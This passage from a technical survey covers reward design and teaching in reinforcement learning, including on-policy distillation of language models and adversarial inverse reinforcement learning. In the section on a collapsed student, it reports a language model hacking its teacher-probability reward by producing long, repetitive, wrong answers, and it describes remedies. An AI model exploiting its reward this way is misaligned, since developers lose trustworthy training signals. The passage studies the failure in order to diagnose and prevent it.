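Sowerby and colleagues focus on the action gap, the difference in value between the best action and the second best. When the gap is large, small errors in the student's estimates are less likely to change its choice. They also want the target behaviour to remain optimal for a student that looks less far ahead. A reward's "subjective discount", $\tilde\gamma$, is the lowest the discount factor can go before the target stops being optimal.

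With the target policy fixed, every Q-value is a weighted sum of the rewards, so a linear program can find the reward with the largest gap:

$$\max_{R,\,\delta}\ \delta\quad\text{subject to}\quad Q_R^{g}(s,\pi^T(s))\ge Q_R^{g}(s,a)+\delta\ \text{ for } g\in\{\gamma,\tilde\gamma\},\quad -1\le R\le 1,$$

for every state $s$ and every action $a$ other than the target's. On a standard small grid with a goal and a lava square, the resulting reward led to 88,364 correct preferences in 100,000 steps, compared with 83,666 for the usual reward. The lowest possible subjective discount did not give the fastest learning, and an intermediate value worked best.

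They drew three principles from their experiments and illustrated these principles on a chain of 60 states with a discount factor of 0.95. One is to penalise each step. The action gap was 0.0024 with a reward of 1 at the goal, 0.0485 with a penalty of 1 per step, and 0.0509 with both. The penalty is equivalent to a goal reward of $1/(1-0.95)=20$ minus a constant 20, so the gap grows twentyfold. But multiplying all rewards by 20 doesn't change which estimate is higher, so the larger gap cannot by itself explain the faster learning.

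By Wiewiora's equivalence between shaping and initial Q-values, a student trained with a step penalty and initial Q-values of 0 behaves like one trained with a goal reward of 1 and initial Q-values of 1. Untried actions then look attractive, so the student explores systematically. The advice to penalise steps therefore depends on the Q-values starting at 0.

Rewards for subgoals should also rise as the goal gets nearer. With a subgoal every three states, the student learned more slowly with a constant subgoal reward than with no subgoals, but much faster with the program's rising rewards. Finally, a reward on every state helps only if its values are well chosen. The program's dense reward had a subjective discount of just 0.21, while another with an action gap near zero performed much worse.

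### Changing the reward as the student learns

A fixed reward may spend its few non-zero values on mistakes that a particular student no longer makes. The adaptive method in the thesis measures informativeness for the student's current policy $\pi$:

$$I(R)=\mathbb{E}_{s,a\sim\pi}\Big[\mu^T(s)\,\pi(a|s)\,\big(A^T(s,a)-A^T(s,\pi)\big)\big(R(s,a)-R(s,\pi)\big)\Big].$$

Here $\mu^T(s)$ is how often the target policy visits state $s$, $A^T$ is the advantage under the target policy, and $A^T(s,\pi)$ and $R(s,\pi)$ are averages over the student's choices. The measure is high when the reward favours actions better than the student's average in states both policies visit. It comes from differentiating one policy-gradient update, but the teacher needs only the student's current policy to calculate it.

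The thesis proves that, with adaptive rewards, a student that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward learns the target behaviour in a number of rounds proportional to the number of actions. A fixed reward equal to the target's advantages would teach the same student in one round, so this result does not show that adapting the reward is better. Adapting should help mainly when the teacher cannot give such a detailed reward.

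The experiments tested that case in a four-room grid, where each action had to carry the same reward throughout each of ten regions. Policy-gradient students learned significantly faster from adaptive rewards than from the designer's reward or a fixed EXPRD reward. The advantage was larger for students that started with bad habits at the doorways. Redesigning the reward 20 or 200 times less often reduced the variance between runs without hurting performance, so the teacher doesn't need to monitor the student constantly.

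### Steering a student at the lowest cost

If the teacher can set any reward for any action in any state, it can induce any deterministic policy, for example by giving a reward of 1 for the target policy's action and 0 for all others. Some targets become impossible when the allowed rewards are more limited. For example, a reward that depends only on the state reached cannot make a student prefer one of two actions that always lead to the same state. Other targets are possible but require more resources than the teacher has.

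In *Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design* (Banihashem, Singla and colleagues, 2022), a teacher forbids certain actions in certain states and looks for the smallest change to the reward that keeps the student from taking them. The size of the change is the Euclidean distance between the old and new rewards. Since the student may learn a policy slightly worse than the best one, every policy within a margin $\epsilon$ of the best must avoid the forbidden actions.

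Suppose a task has a single state, with a reward of 10 for a forbidden action and 4 for a permitted one, and the permitted action's reward must end up at least 0.2 higher. The smallest change, measured by Euclidean distance, lowers the first reward to 6.9 and raises the second to 7.1, a distance of about 4.4. Lowering only the forbidden action's reward, to 3.8, would be a change of 6.2.

In larger tasks, the teacher also has to decide which of the many permitted policies to aim for. Banihashem and colleagues proved that finding even approximately the smallest change is NP-hard, so an efficient algorithm for the general problem is unlikely to exist. A solution always exists if at least one policy is permitted, but the size of the change must be at least proportional to the return the student gives up by following the best permitted policy instead of the best policy overall.

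The best permitted policy may also be a poor target. In one test world with goals worth 50, 10 and 5, the action leading to the 50 was forbidden. A local search steered the agent to the goal worth 5, because the goal worth 10 required larger changes to the reward. The search's solution scored 3.8 on a measure combining the size of the reward change and the agent's return, where lower is better, while steering towards the best permitted policy scored 15.0.

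### Teachers that learn from their students' progress

A teacher without a target policy can use reinforcement learning to find out what helps students. In Lewandowski, Muslimani and colleagues' *Reinforcement Teaching* (2022), one student's training run is a single episode for the teacher. The teacher's state is the student's parameters $\theta$, since these determine how the student will respond to further training. Its actions change some part of that training. With $m(\theta)$ as the student's performance, the teacher's reward is

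$$-1+m(\theta')-m(\theta)$$

for each step until the student reaches a set level. The −1 favours fast teaching, and the difference is the student's learning progress, which tells the teacher at once whether its last action helped.

The student's neural network has too many parameters for the teacher to interpret easily, so Lewandowski and colleagues summarised the student by a sample of its inputs and outputs. In a maze of four rooms, the area under the students' learning curve was 26.5 with this summary and 2.1 with the raw parameters. For a simulated robot arm, the areas were 34.6 and 13.9. A simpler handmade summary came close, at 24.6 for the maze and 31.2 for the arm. Removing learning progress from the teacher's reward lowered the areas to 20.3 and 16.5.

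The progress term is presented as potential-based shaping, but the potential is not zero when the episode ends, so the teacher earns a little extra reward if the student finishes above the required level. This is harmless when performance is an accuracy between 0 and 1, because the extra reward is always worth less than one step. If performance were measured on a larger scale, the teacher could gain by delaying the finish.

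These teachers chose starting positions, goals and step sizes. The framework also covers changes to the student's objective, but none of the teachers tested set rewards. A step-size teacher trained only on synthetic data improved on the best constant step size for two simple image datasets, but not for the harder CIFAR-10.

### Paying other learners

A teacher may also take part in the task and have its own interests. *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that can give each other rewards. In the two-player version of its Escape Room game, one player must pull a lever, losing 1, before the other can leave through a door and collect 10. Without an incentive, neither player has a reason to pull the lever. Transferring 2 to the player who pulls it would leave that player with a gain of 1 and the other with 8.

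An agent that treats paying as just another action has trouble learning this, because the payment changes the other player's behaviour only after several updates, usually in later episodes. In Yang and colleagues' method, LIO, each agent therefore has a separate incentive function with parameters $\eta$. The recipients update their policies on their own rewards plus the payments and then act again. The payer adjusts $\eta$ to increase

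$$J(\hat\theta)-\alpha\sum_t\gamma^t\,\lVert r_\eta(o_t,a_t)\rVert_1,$$

where $J$ is the payer's own return from the game, $\hat\theta$ is the recipients' updated parameters, $r_\eta$ is the payments given the payer's observation $o_t$ and the others' actions $a_t$, and $\alpha$ sets how much paying costs. The gradient passes through the recipients' updates, as LIRPG's does through its student's. LIO agents consistently found the best outcome in the Escape Room and a near-optimal division of labour in Cleanup, a more complex game. The payer has no target policy for the others and rewards whatever increases its own return, so the method does not guarantee a good result for everyone.

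### When the teacher is wrong about the student

In the corridor, much can depend on the student's initial estimates. Suppose the teacher assumes they start at zero, but they start at −1. Half of all students try moving left first in square 1. Staying there forever at −0.0729 per step is worth −0.729, so their estimate for left rises from −1 towards that value, while their estimate for right stays at −1. These students never try moving right unless they sometimes act at random.

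A teacher who knew the true starting values could solve this by adding 1 to the potential of every square except the goal. This would reduce the reward by 0.1 for each move before the last and by 1 for reaching the goal. The student would then learn exactly as the teacher first intended, even though the change seems to punish success.

An adaptive teacher's estimate of the student's policy can also be out of date. Suppose three actions have advantages of 0, −1 and −5, and rewards must lie between −1 and 1. For a student that chooses at random, the most informative reward is 1 for the first two actions and −1 for the third. Once the student has stopped choosing the third action, the teacher should start penalising the second. If the teacher's estimate is still the random policy, it keeps rewarding the first two equally, and the student never learns which is better. This reward breaks the usual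 condition on the allowed set, because it makes the second action optimal when it is not optimal under the designer's reward. A teacher that follows the condition cannot cause this permanent confusion, so its outdated estimate only delays a student that eventually finds an optimal policy.

*Student/Teacher Advising through Reward Augmentation* (Reid, 2020) tested feedback without that protection. The student was a hunter on a grid that received a reward of −1 for each step until it caught its prey, and the teacher was a Q-learning agent that had already played 20,000 episodes. A penalty of 10 for every action the teacher rated below the best one sped up learning at first, but after a couple of thousand episodes the student's performance levelled off below that of ordinary Q-learning. Reid suggests that the teacher kept penalising actions that were improvements. Penalising only the worst action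 sped up learning less but did less long-term harm.

Adding a bonus for the best action severely slowed learning and may have prevented it. If the bonus is larger than the penalty for each step, a student that knows the right moves gets more reward by prolonging the chase than by catching the prey.

A reward designed for the wrong learning rule can still work, since Zheng and colleagues' Q-learning students learned from a reward fitted to actor-critic agents. But a reward can fail if its margin is too small. In the single-state example above, a student that accepts any policy within 0.5 of the best reward might still take the forbidden action.

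LIO can fit a model of each recipient's behaviour and differentiate through simulated updates, but this assumes that the recipients learn by reinforcement. If a recipient never changes its policy, the predicted response never occurs and the incentives are wasted. Observing the real response is better where possible. Yang and colleagues found that LIO performed better when it waited for the recipients' actual updates before changing the incentives.

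## Using a teacher model's probabilities as the student's reward

A language model is a policy whose actions are tokens (words or parts of words). Given any text, it outputs a probability for every possible next token. If one model already does a task well, a developer can use that model's probabilities to score another model's text, without deriving a separate reward for each state from a known target policy.

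In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own answer to a prompt, and the teacher model computes the probability of each token in that answer. Training makes a token more likely if the teacher gave it a higher probability than the student did, and less likely if the teacher gave it a lower one. The method is now common in the later stages of training language models. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Li, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) lists Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5 as models trained with it.

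Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* uses a chess analogy to compare on-policy distillation with two other methods. Training on text the teacher has written is like watching a grandmaster. Every move is instructive, but a novice rarely reaches those positions, and after an early mistake the student faces states it has never trained on. Reinforcement learning with a single reward for a correct final answer is like playing without a coach. The student learns from positions it reaches itself, but can't tell from a loss which move caused it. In on-policy distillation, the teacher scores every move in the student's own games.

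The detailed feedback reduces the compute needed for training. Qwen3's developers started with a student that scored 55.0% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, after training on teacher-written text. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU-hours, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% in 1,800. The comparison assumes that a trained teacher is already available, so it does not show that distillation could replace reinforcement learning altogether.

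### From a divergence to a reward

Let the state $s$ be the prompt plus the text so far, and let $a$ be the next token. The reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence between the student $\pi_\theta$ and the teacher $\pi_T$ is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\|\pi_T)=\sum_a\pi_\theta(a|s)\big[\log\pi_\theta(a|s)-\log\pi_T(a|s)\big].$$

"Reverse" means that the average uses the student's probabilities instead of the teacher's. Separating the two logarithms and changing the sign gives

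$$-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\|\pi_T)=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\log\pi_T(a|s)\big]+H(\pi_\theta),$$

where $H(\pi_\theta)=-\sum_a\pi_\theta(a|s)\log\pi_\theta(a|s)$ is the entropy, a measure of how widely the student spreads its choices. Minimising the divergence is therefore the same as maximising a reward, the teacher's log-probability, plus the entropy. With the reward alone, the student would do best by always choosing the teacher's most probable token. The entropy term counteracts this, and the best policy for the sum is an exact copy of the teacher's distribution.

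The student's probabilities appear twice in the divergence, as weights and inside a logarithm. The logarithm's own derivative averages to zero, because $\sum_a\pi_\theta\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta=\nabla_\theta\sum_a\pi_\theta=\nabla_\theta 1=0$. This leaves

$$-\nabla_\theta D_{\mathrm{KL}}=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\big(\log\pi_T(a|s)-\log\pi_\theta(a|s)\big)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a|s)\Big],$$

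which is the policy gradient with a difference of log-probabilities in place of the return. In the following example, the last row treats all the remaining tokens as one.

| Next token | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.2 | 0.6 | $\log 3\approx+1.10$ |
| Second | 0.5 | 0.05 | $\log 0.1\approx-2.30$ |
| Any other | 0.3 | 0.35 | +0.15 |

Training pushes the first token's probability up and the second's down, with a stronger push on the second. The signals' average, weighted by the student's probabilities, is −0.89, which is minus the divergence. All the signals reach zero once the student matches the teacher.

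The usual implementation sets the discount factor to zero, so each token's score ignores the text that follows it. Thinking Machines Lab found that counting later tokens did not help in practice. The score measures how likely the teacher finds a token in its context rather than whether the answer is right. In one of the lab's examples, the student treats a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as plain arithmetic. The wrong final answer gets no penalty because it follows predictably from the earlier text, and the penalties fall on the tokens that began the wrong line of reasoning.

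The sign of the signal seems to matter more than its size. Lin, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Really Need KL Divergence for On-Policy Distillation*, replaced the signal with +1 when the teacher's probability was higher than the student's and −1 when it was lower. Across seven student–teacher pairs, average scores stayed within about one point of ordinary distillation. On one pair, they rewarded only the tokens to which the teacher gave more than about 2.2 times the student's probability. Fewer than 1.5% of all tokens qualified, yet the student scored 64.5, compared with 64.1 for ordinary distillation. They suggest that size matters little because the student keeps returning to similar states, where the sign reverses if the student's probability has moved past the teacher's.

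### One success and one collapse

Thinking Machines Lab called this reward "unhackable", because a low divergence always means that the teacher gives the student's behaviour a high probability. This protects the student only if the teacher gives high probabilities to good answers. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (Cui, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compared two pairs of models on AIME problems from 2024 to 2026. The teacher gave high probabilities to good answers in only one of the pairs.

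| Model | Correct | Answers that hit the length limit | Severe repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| JustRL (teacher) | 39.3% | 13.8% | 0% |
| Its student, before | 20.9% | 12.5% | 0% |
| Its student, after | 37.1% | 16.5% | 0% |
| Qwen3-4B (teacher) | 19.6% | 2.1% | 0% |
| Its student, before | 0.2% | 4.1% | 4.2% |
| Its student, after | 5.4% | 99.4% | 38.0% |

In the successful pair, the teacher was the student's starting model after further reinforcement learning. To test whether training had enabled the student to solve new problems, Cui and colleagues sampled 256 answers to each problem from the student before and after training. Where only the trained student had succeeded, they sampled 768 more answers from the original one and checked the reasoning by hand. They then found no problem that only the trained student could solve.

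The original student could solve 73 problems and the trained student 65, but the original student had more attempts, so the lower count is only weak evidence that training took away any of the student's abilities. Training clearly made the student succeed more often, raising its success rate on 90.6% of the problems it could already solve, and a second teacher produced a similar pattern. This helps people who want one answer per question much more than those who can generate hundreds of answers and check them all.

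In the other pair, the student was a base model, trained only to continue text. Its accuracy rose slightly, but nearly all its answers ran to the 8,192-token limit. The training loss fell as smoothly as in the successful pair, so the optimisation had worked, but the student had hacked its reward, the teacher's probabilities.

Cui and colleagues traced the problem to the teacher's scores before training. They ranked the untrained student's answers by average signal and divided them into ten groups. With JustRL as teacher, answers in the higher groups were more often correct and closer in length to the teacher's own. With Qwen3-4B, answers in the highest groups were long, repetitive and almost always incorrect. Such answers were rare at first, but training made them more common. Teachers with 8 and 30 billion parameters had the same fault.

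This may happen because both models predict the next token almost with certainty once a passage has repeated several times, so the signal is close to zero. If most of a poorly matched student's other tokens get negative signals, a long loop raises the answer's average signal. The teacher can give the loop high probability without having to start one itself, because the student writes the beginning.

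Two remedies helped without changing the teacher. The first excluded answers that hit the length limit from the loss. This raised the average score over four competitions from 10.2% to 13.2%, although only about a tenth of the answers still contributed to training. The gain was 2.6 points with the 30-billion-parameter teacher but only 0.5 with the 8-billion-parameter one. The second remedy fine-tuned the student on the teacher's text before distillation, so that it rarely produced loops to begin with. The student then reached 16.4%, partly because it was already better when distillation began.

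These were all small models working on mathematics, and more samples might show that the original student could solve more of the problems.

### When the teacher and the designer's reward disagree

The designer's reward in this setting is usually a check of the final answer. *Reward-Gated On-Policy Distillation* (Akhondzadeh, Lingam et al., 2026) describes two ways the teacher's signal can conflict with this reward. If the student reaches a correct answer by a route to which the teacher assigns low probability, training suppresses a method that works. For example, the second token in the table of signals would still have had a signal of −2.30 if it had led to a correct answer. The student may also write a wrong answer to which the teacher assigns high probability, and training then leaves the mistake alone or strengthens it.

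Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *On-policy Distillation with Verifiable Reward* that the teacher's signal was negative in a correct answer or positive in a wrong one for 40% to 50% of tokens, and that this share stayed stable throughout training. This share overstates the harm, since a correct answer can contain poor steps and a wrong answer can contain good ones.

Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test in *When to Follow the Teacher*. In each of 512 answers, they found the position where the student and teacher disagreed most, replaced the token there with the teacher's most probable one, and had the student finish the answer. This turned a wrong answer into a right one in 9.6% of cases and a right answer into a wrong one in 9.8%. Some of these reversals may have happened because the student rewrote the rest of the answer, regardless of the new token. Even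 so, the test provides no evidence that following the teacher at these points helps on average.

A better teacher can give harmful advice because its choices suit its own ability to carry out the later steps, not the student's. For example, a student might solve a problem 50% of the time with one method and 10% of the time with a second, while the teacher uses the second and succeeds 90% of the time. If training moves a tenth of the student's attempts from the first method to the second, the student's success rate falls by 4 percentage points, and it recovers only if the student gets better at the second method. Sabbaghi and colleagues proved that a small step towards a better teacher can lower the student's return in this way, and that adding the designer's reward to the objective does not always prevent it.

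### Three remedies from 2026

One remedy uses the teacher's signal only when it agrees with the designer's reward. Akhondzadeh and colleagues train on a correct answer only if the teacher assigns it a higher probability than the student does, and on a wrong answer only if the teacher assigns it a lower one. With a 14-billion-parameter teacher and a 1.5-billion-parameter student, this raised the average score over six benchmarks from 44.0 to 46.9 when answers were limited to 1,024 tokens, and from 50.9 to 53.7 when the limit was about eight times as long. Training still made the student worse at following instructions.

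Lin, Zhao and colleagues apply the gate to single tokens. With $\ell=\log\pi_T-\log\pi_\theta$, the signal becomes

$$\max(0,\ell)\ \text{in a correct answer},\qquad \min(0,\ell)\ \text{in a wrong one}.$$

The answer's correctness sets the direction of each training update, and the teacher sets its size. A student that started at 42.0 reached 49.1 with a gate that discards some tokens and 47.8 without it. In a control run trained only on the discarded tokens, the student reached 44.6, so the gate also removes some useful guidance.

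The second remedy weights each of the teacher's choices by its advantage $A(s,a)$, which is how much the choice changes the probability that the student itself will finish correctly. Sabbaghi and colleagues maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi_\theta}\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_T}\big[A(s,a)\log\pi_\theta(a|s)\big],$$

where the states come from the student's own answers. Measuring the advantage directly would require new answers from every alternative token. They estimate it instead from ordinary student answers and their final rewards, reweighted by the ratio of teacher to student probability. A 1.7-billion-parameter student reached 35.0% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 32.6% for reverse-KL distillation and 22.3% for reinforcement learning on final answers. Ordinary distillation remained slightly better on a test covering seven programming languages.

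They also proved that a sufficiently small exact step on this objective never lowers the student's return, but the guarantee covers only the next step. In the two-method example, the teacher's method has a negative advantage for the current student, so the weighting would steer the student away from a method that could work better for it after practice.

Extrapolation, the third remedy, goes further in the teacher's direction. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning beyond Teacher*, introduce a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, usually the student before training, and treat $\log(\pi_T/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ as the reward. A weight $\lambda$ sets its strength relative to a penalty for moving away from the reference. The best policy then satisfies, up to a normalising constant,

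$$\log\pi_\theta=\log\pi_T+(\lambda-1)\big(\log\pi_T-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

With $\lambda=1$, this is ordinary distillation. In the three-token example, $\lambda=1.25$ would raise the first token's probability to about 0.67, above the teacher's 0.6, and lower the second's to about 0.02, below the teacher's 0.05. At $\lambda=1.5$, training could become unstable, which Yang and colleagues attribute to the student exploiting tokens whose ratio is large by accident.

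The first two remedies need answers that a person or program can check. Extrapolation does not, but it relies even more on the teacher, since it also amplifies the teacher's mistakes.

### Whether a student can surpass its teacher

A student that copies its teacher perfectly will score the same as its teacher. To score higher, it has to stop copying before it matches the teacher exactly or use other information, such as the designer's reward.

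In most comparisons, a student trained by ordinary distillation performs worse than its teacher. Lin, Long and colleagues found this on average for all seven teacher-student pairs they tested. *Solving Without Stopping* (2026) reports that smaller students end up further below the teacher, and that a trained student's accuracy in one attempt never reached what the same student could achieve with many attempts before training.

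The evidence that extrapolation lets a student outperform its teacher is mixed. Yang and colleagues used a teacher trained with reinforcement learning from the student's own starting model. The teacher averaged 46.0 on four mathematics benchmarks, and the student averaged 48.0. Another 100 steps of reinforcement learning raised the teacher's score only to 46.9, so stopping its training early doesn't fully explain the student's lead. But when Lin, Zhao and colleagues ran the same method in a similar setting, the student scored 47.9 and the teacher 50.4. When Yang and colleagues used a much larger teacher, their student scored 45.3 and the teacher 59.7.

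A clearer case comes from ALFWorld, a household game whose tasks take many steps. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Teacher*, trained a small Gemma model on it, using a 31-billion-parameter teacher that succeeded 68.9% of the time. The student's success rate rose from 16.5% to 82.8%, then fell to 73.7% as training continued. At its peak, the student solved 57.4% of the tasks the teacher usually failed and more than 90% of those the teacher usually solved.

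Their explanation is that distillation improves the student's weak decisions faster than it worsens the good ones. Suppose a task needs two correct decisions, and the teacher makes each with probability 0.83, for a success rate of 68.9%. The student starts at 0.99 on the first decision and 0.10 on the second, so it succeeds 9.9% of the time. If the second improves to 0.83 before the first has fallen much, the student succeeds about 82% of the time. Further training lowers the first to 0.83 as well, which brings the student's success rate down to the teacher's 68.9%.

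Different kinds of task peak at different times, so no single stopping point keeps all the gains. Zhong and colleagues instead withhold the teacher's signal from actions in successful episodes if the teacher gives them a lower probability than the student does. They also raise the probability of such an action if it falls below one half. Students trained this way finished up to 20.0 points above their teachers. *Reinforcing What the Student Has Learned* (2026) reports another student that scored 76.1% against its teacher's 73.8%, while ordinary distillation and extrapolation both left the same student below the teacher.

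*On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (Tang and Yang, 2026) tested separately whether distillation teaches facts and whether it teaches the skill of combining them. The facts were entries in random lookup tables, which a model can only memorise, and the skill was evaluating branching calculations after initial training on single-chain calculations. Distillation raised accuracy on unseen branching structures to 79.1%, compared with 0.7% in a control whose teacher lacked the skill. When the teacher knew extra facts, its students correctly answered only 13.1% of simple questions about those facts.

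The reverse divergence weights each token by the student's probability, so a fact the student hardly ever produces gets almost no weight. Tang and Yang transferred much more factual knowledge when they used the forward divergence, which weights tokens by the teacher's probability.

Their result on skills seems to conflict with Cui and colleagues' finding of no newly solvable problems. The difference may be that the student in the skills experiment already knew every step of the branching calculations. The teacher could then reward each step even if the student never got the whole answer right. Competition problems may require steps that a small student never writes, so the teacher cannot reward them.

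### Generating well and judging well

Qwen3-4B wrote clean answers but gave high scores to repetitive ones. A teacher's benchmark results measure its ability to generate good text, but on-policy distillation relies on a different ability, scoring the student's text.

Several other results also suggest that a better-performing teacher does not always teach better. In *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026), the teacher with the best performance improved the student least. *Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty* (2026) reports that a teacher with additional training taught well even on problems it could not solve, while a teacher trained by the same recipe as the student failed to teach even on problems it could always solve. When Li and colleagues trained JustRL as the student of a 7-billion-parameter teacher that scored slightly higher, JustRL fell back to about its level before reinforcement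 learning. The same happened when the teacher was JustRL's own earlier version.

A teacher's scores can also become less reliable over the course of a single answer, as the student's text moves away from anything the teacher would write. Li and colleagues let a teacher take over long student answers at different points. When the teacher took over after 1,000 tokens, its accuracy was 37 percentage points higher than the student's would have been if it had continued alone, but after 16,000 tokens the gain was only 2 points. Token limits of 3,000 to 7,000 worked best in training, and limits of 10,000 or more led to late collapses.

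Before training, a developer can have the teacher score a sample of the student's answers and check whether the correct ones score higher. This check would have exposed the fault in the collapsed Qwen3 pair, but it would not have caught every failure. Li and colleagues found that a teacher that failed to improve its student ranked a correct answer above a wrong one 75% of the time, slightly more often than a teacher that succeeded (73%). They suspect that the failing teacher's signals for different tokens partly cancelled out, but did not test this. A short trial run is also unreliable, since *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* found that fast early progress did not predict the student's final performance.

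## Inferring a reward from demonstrations and reusing it under new dynamics

On-policy distillation trains a student to act like its teacher. If the dynamics change, so that the same actions have different effects, the teacher's choices may be wrong even though its goal is still right. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to recover the goal by inferring a reward function from an expert's behaviour. A new student can then train on that reward in the changed environment and learn a policy suited to it.

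How badly a copied policy performs depends on how the dynamics change. *oIRL* (2020) reports tests on a simulated four-legged robot called the ant. After the researchers shortened one leg, a policy learned on the original body scored 134.3, while a policy trained on the new body with the true reward scored 335.4. When they instead doubled the length of every leg, the scores were −11.6 and 142.9.

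### When two actions trade places

Suppose an agent makes a single choice. From the start state $s$, action $a$ leads to state $x$, where the agent receives 1, and action $b$ leads to state $y$, where it receives 0. The episode then ends. With a discount factor of 0.9, the best possible return is 0.9, so an expert prefers $a$.

Many rewards explain this preference. One depends on states alone and gives 1 in $x$ and 0 everywhere else. Another is the same reward shaped by the true values, $V(s)=0.9$, $V(x)=1$ and $V(y)=0$. For the two actions it pays

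$$\hat r(s,a)=0.9\times1-0.9=0,\qquad \hat r(s,b)=0.9\times0-0.9=-0.9,$$

and it pays nothing in $x$ or $y$, where subtracting the value cancels the reward. Both rewards make $a$ optimal. Now swap the destinations, so that $a$ leads to $y$ and $b$ leads to $x$.

| Reward used in training | Return for $a$ | Return for $b$ | Student's choice | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shaped, on state and action | 0 | −0.9 | $a$ | 0 |
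| On states alone | 0 | 0.9 | $b$ | 0.9 |

The shaped reward fails because it assigns the value of $x$ to the action that used to lead there. If the bonus $0.9V(s')-V(s)$ used the state the agent actually reached, $a$ would now receive −0.9 and $b$ would receive 0, and the student would choose correctly. By the shaping theorem, a bonus computed this way leaves the optimal policy unchanged under any dynamics. But $a$ always led to $x$ in the expert's environment, so we cannot tell from the demonstrations whether the expert valued $a$ or $x$.

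The reward that fails here is also the easiest to learn from, because the student can choose the correct action without looking ahead. The reward designed for the corridor of four squares, which gave 0 for "right" and a penalty for "left", is also easy to learn from but fails when the controls are reversed. Choosing "right" in square 1 then keeps the student there with a reward of 0, while every step towards the goal is penalised. Walking to the goal is worth about −0.49, so the student's best policy is never to go there.

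### Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call a learned reward disentangled if it gives the same optimal policy as the true reward under every dynamics in a given set. Their method, AIRL, is meant to learn such a reward by separating it from shaping terms.

AIRL assumes that the expert acts partly at random, choosing each action with probability proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)}$, where $Q$ includes a bonus for later randomness. The action frequencies then show how much better one action is than another. In the two-action example, this expert would pick $a$ about 71% of the time, because $e^{0.9}/(e^{0.9}+1)\approx0.71$. The log-odds are 0.9, so $x$ must be worth 1 more than $y$. If the expert always picked $a$, we could infer only that $x$ is better.

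The method trains a student against a discriminator, a classifier that estimates the probability that a step came from the expert instead of the student:

$$D(s,a,s')=\frac{e^{f(s,a,s')}}{e^{f(s,a,s')}+\pi(a|s)},\qquad f(s,a,s')=g(s)+\gamma h(s')-h(s).$$

Here $\pi(a|s)$ is the student's probability of taking action $a$ in state $s$. The network $g$ is the reward term, and the network $h$ is the shaping term.

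1. Collect the expert's trajectories, and start with an untrained student and discriminator.
2. Let the student act, and record its steps.
3. Train $g$ and $h$ by logistic regression to tell the expert's steps from the student's.
4. Update the student with any reinforcement learning algorithm on the reward $\log D-\log(1-D)$, which simplifies to $f-\log\pi(a|s)$.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the discriminator can no longer tell the two apart.
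6. Keep $g$, and train a new student on it in the changed environment.

When training succeeds, the student acts like the expert and $D$ is one half everywhere, so $e^f$ equals the expert's probability for each action and $f$ is the logarithm of that probability. Under AIRL's assumption about the expert, this logarithm is the action's advantage in the original environment. If $f$ were an unrestricted function of state and action, AIRL would return the kind of reward that failed after the swap.

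Splitting $f$ into $g$ and $h$ lets $h$ account for the shaping. Fu and colleagues give $g$ only the state as input, because a $g$ that also took the action could learn the whole advantage and leave $h$ at zero. If transitions are deterministic and the true reward $r$ depends only on the state, $g$ ends up equal to $r$ and $h$ to the optimal value function, each up to a constant.

### What the guarantee requires

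Their theorem assumes that the true reward depends only on the state and that the dynamics meet a condition called decomposability. Under these assumptions, any state-only reward $r'$ that reproduces the expert's preferences in the original environment is disentangled for all dynamics.

The proof starts from the fact that two rewards produce the same preferences if their Q-values differ by some function $c(s)$ of the state alone. This requires

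$$r'(s)=r(s)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[c(s')\,|\,s,a\big]-c(s)\quad\text{for every action }a.$$

The left side does not depend on the action, so the right side cannot either. If moves are deterministic, all states reachable in one step from $s$ must therefore have the same $c$. Fu and colleagues call two states linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, and they extend the links in chains. Decomposability means that these chains connect all the states, in which case $c$ is constant and $r'$ differs from $r$ only by a constant.

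A chessboard on which every move changes the colour of the square does not meet the condition. Squares are linked only to others of the same colour, so the inferred reward can contain a bonus for white squares and a matching penalty for black ones. These balance as long as the agent has to alternate between colours, but if new dynamics let it stand still, it can stay on a white square and collect the bonus forever. Demonstrations from a board where the agent could already stand still would rule this out.

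When transitions are random, the equation determines only averages of $c$, so linked states are not enough to determine $c$ itself. For example, if every action leads to the same random mixture of states, the expert's choices give no information about those states.

Fu and colleagues also state a converse, that a reward disentangled for all dynamics must depend on the state alone. This is true of rewards that depend on states and actions. Under some dynamics, two actions lead to the same state, so they are equally good under the true reward, and the learned reward must be the same for both. The converse does not hold for rewards that also depend on the next state, since potential-based shaping computed from the state actually reached leaves the optimal policy unchanged under any dynamics.

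The leftover constant doesn't change which policy is best if all episodes last equally long, but it can if the student can end them. For example, with a discount factor of 0.9 and a constant of 0.2 per step, a student that never finishes gets a return of 2, while one that immediately finishes and collects a goal reward of 1 gets only 1.2. The method in *Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arnob, 2020) also learns a reward for the state that follows the end of an episode, as if the agent stayed there forever, so any constant adds the same amount to every policy's return.

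Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider decomposability too restrictive and too hard to check. They replace it with a condition on the matrix $P$ of transition probabilities between states under the optimal policy. As the discount factor approaches 1, the condition is that the rank of $P-I$ is one less than the number of states. They prove that large random matrices almost always satisfy this.

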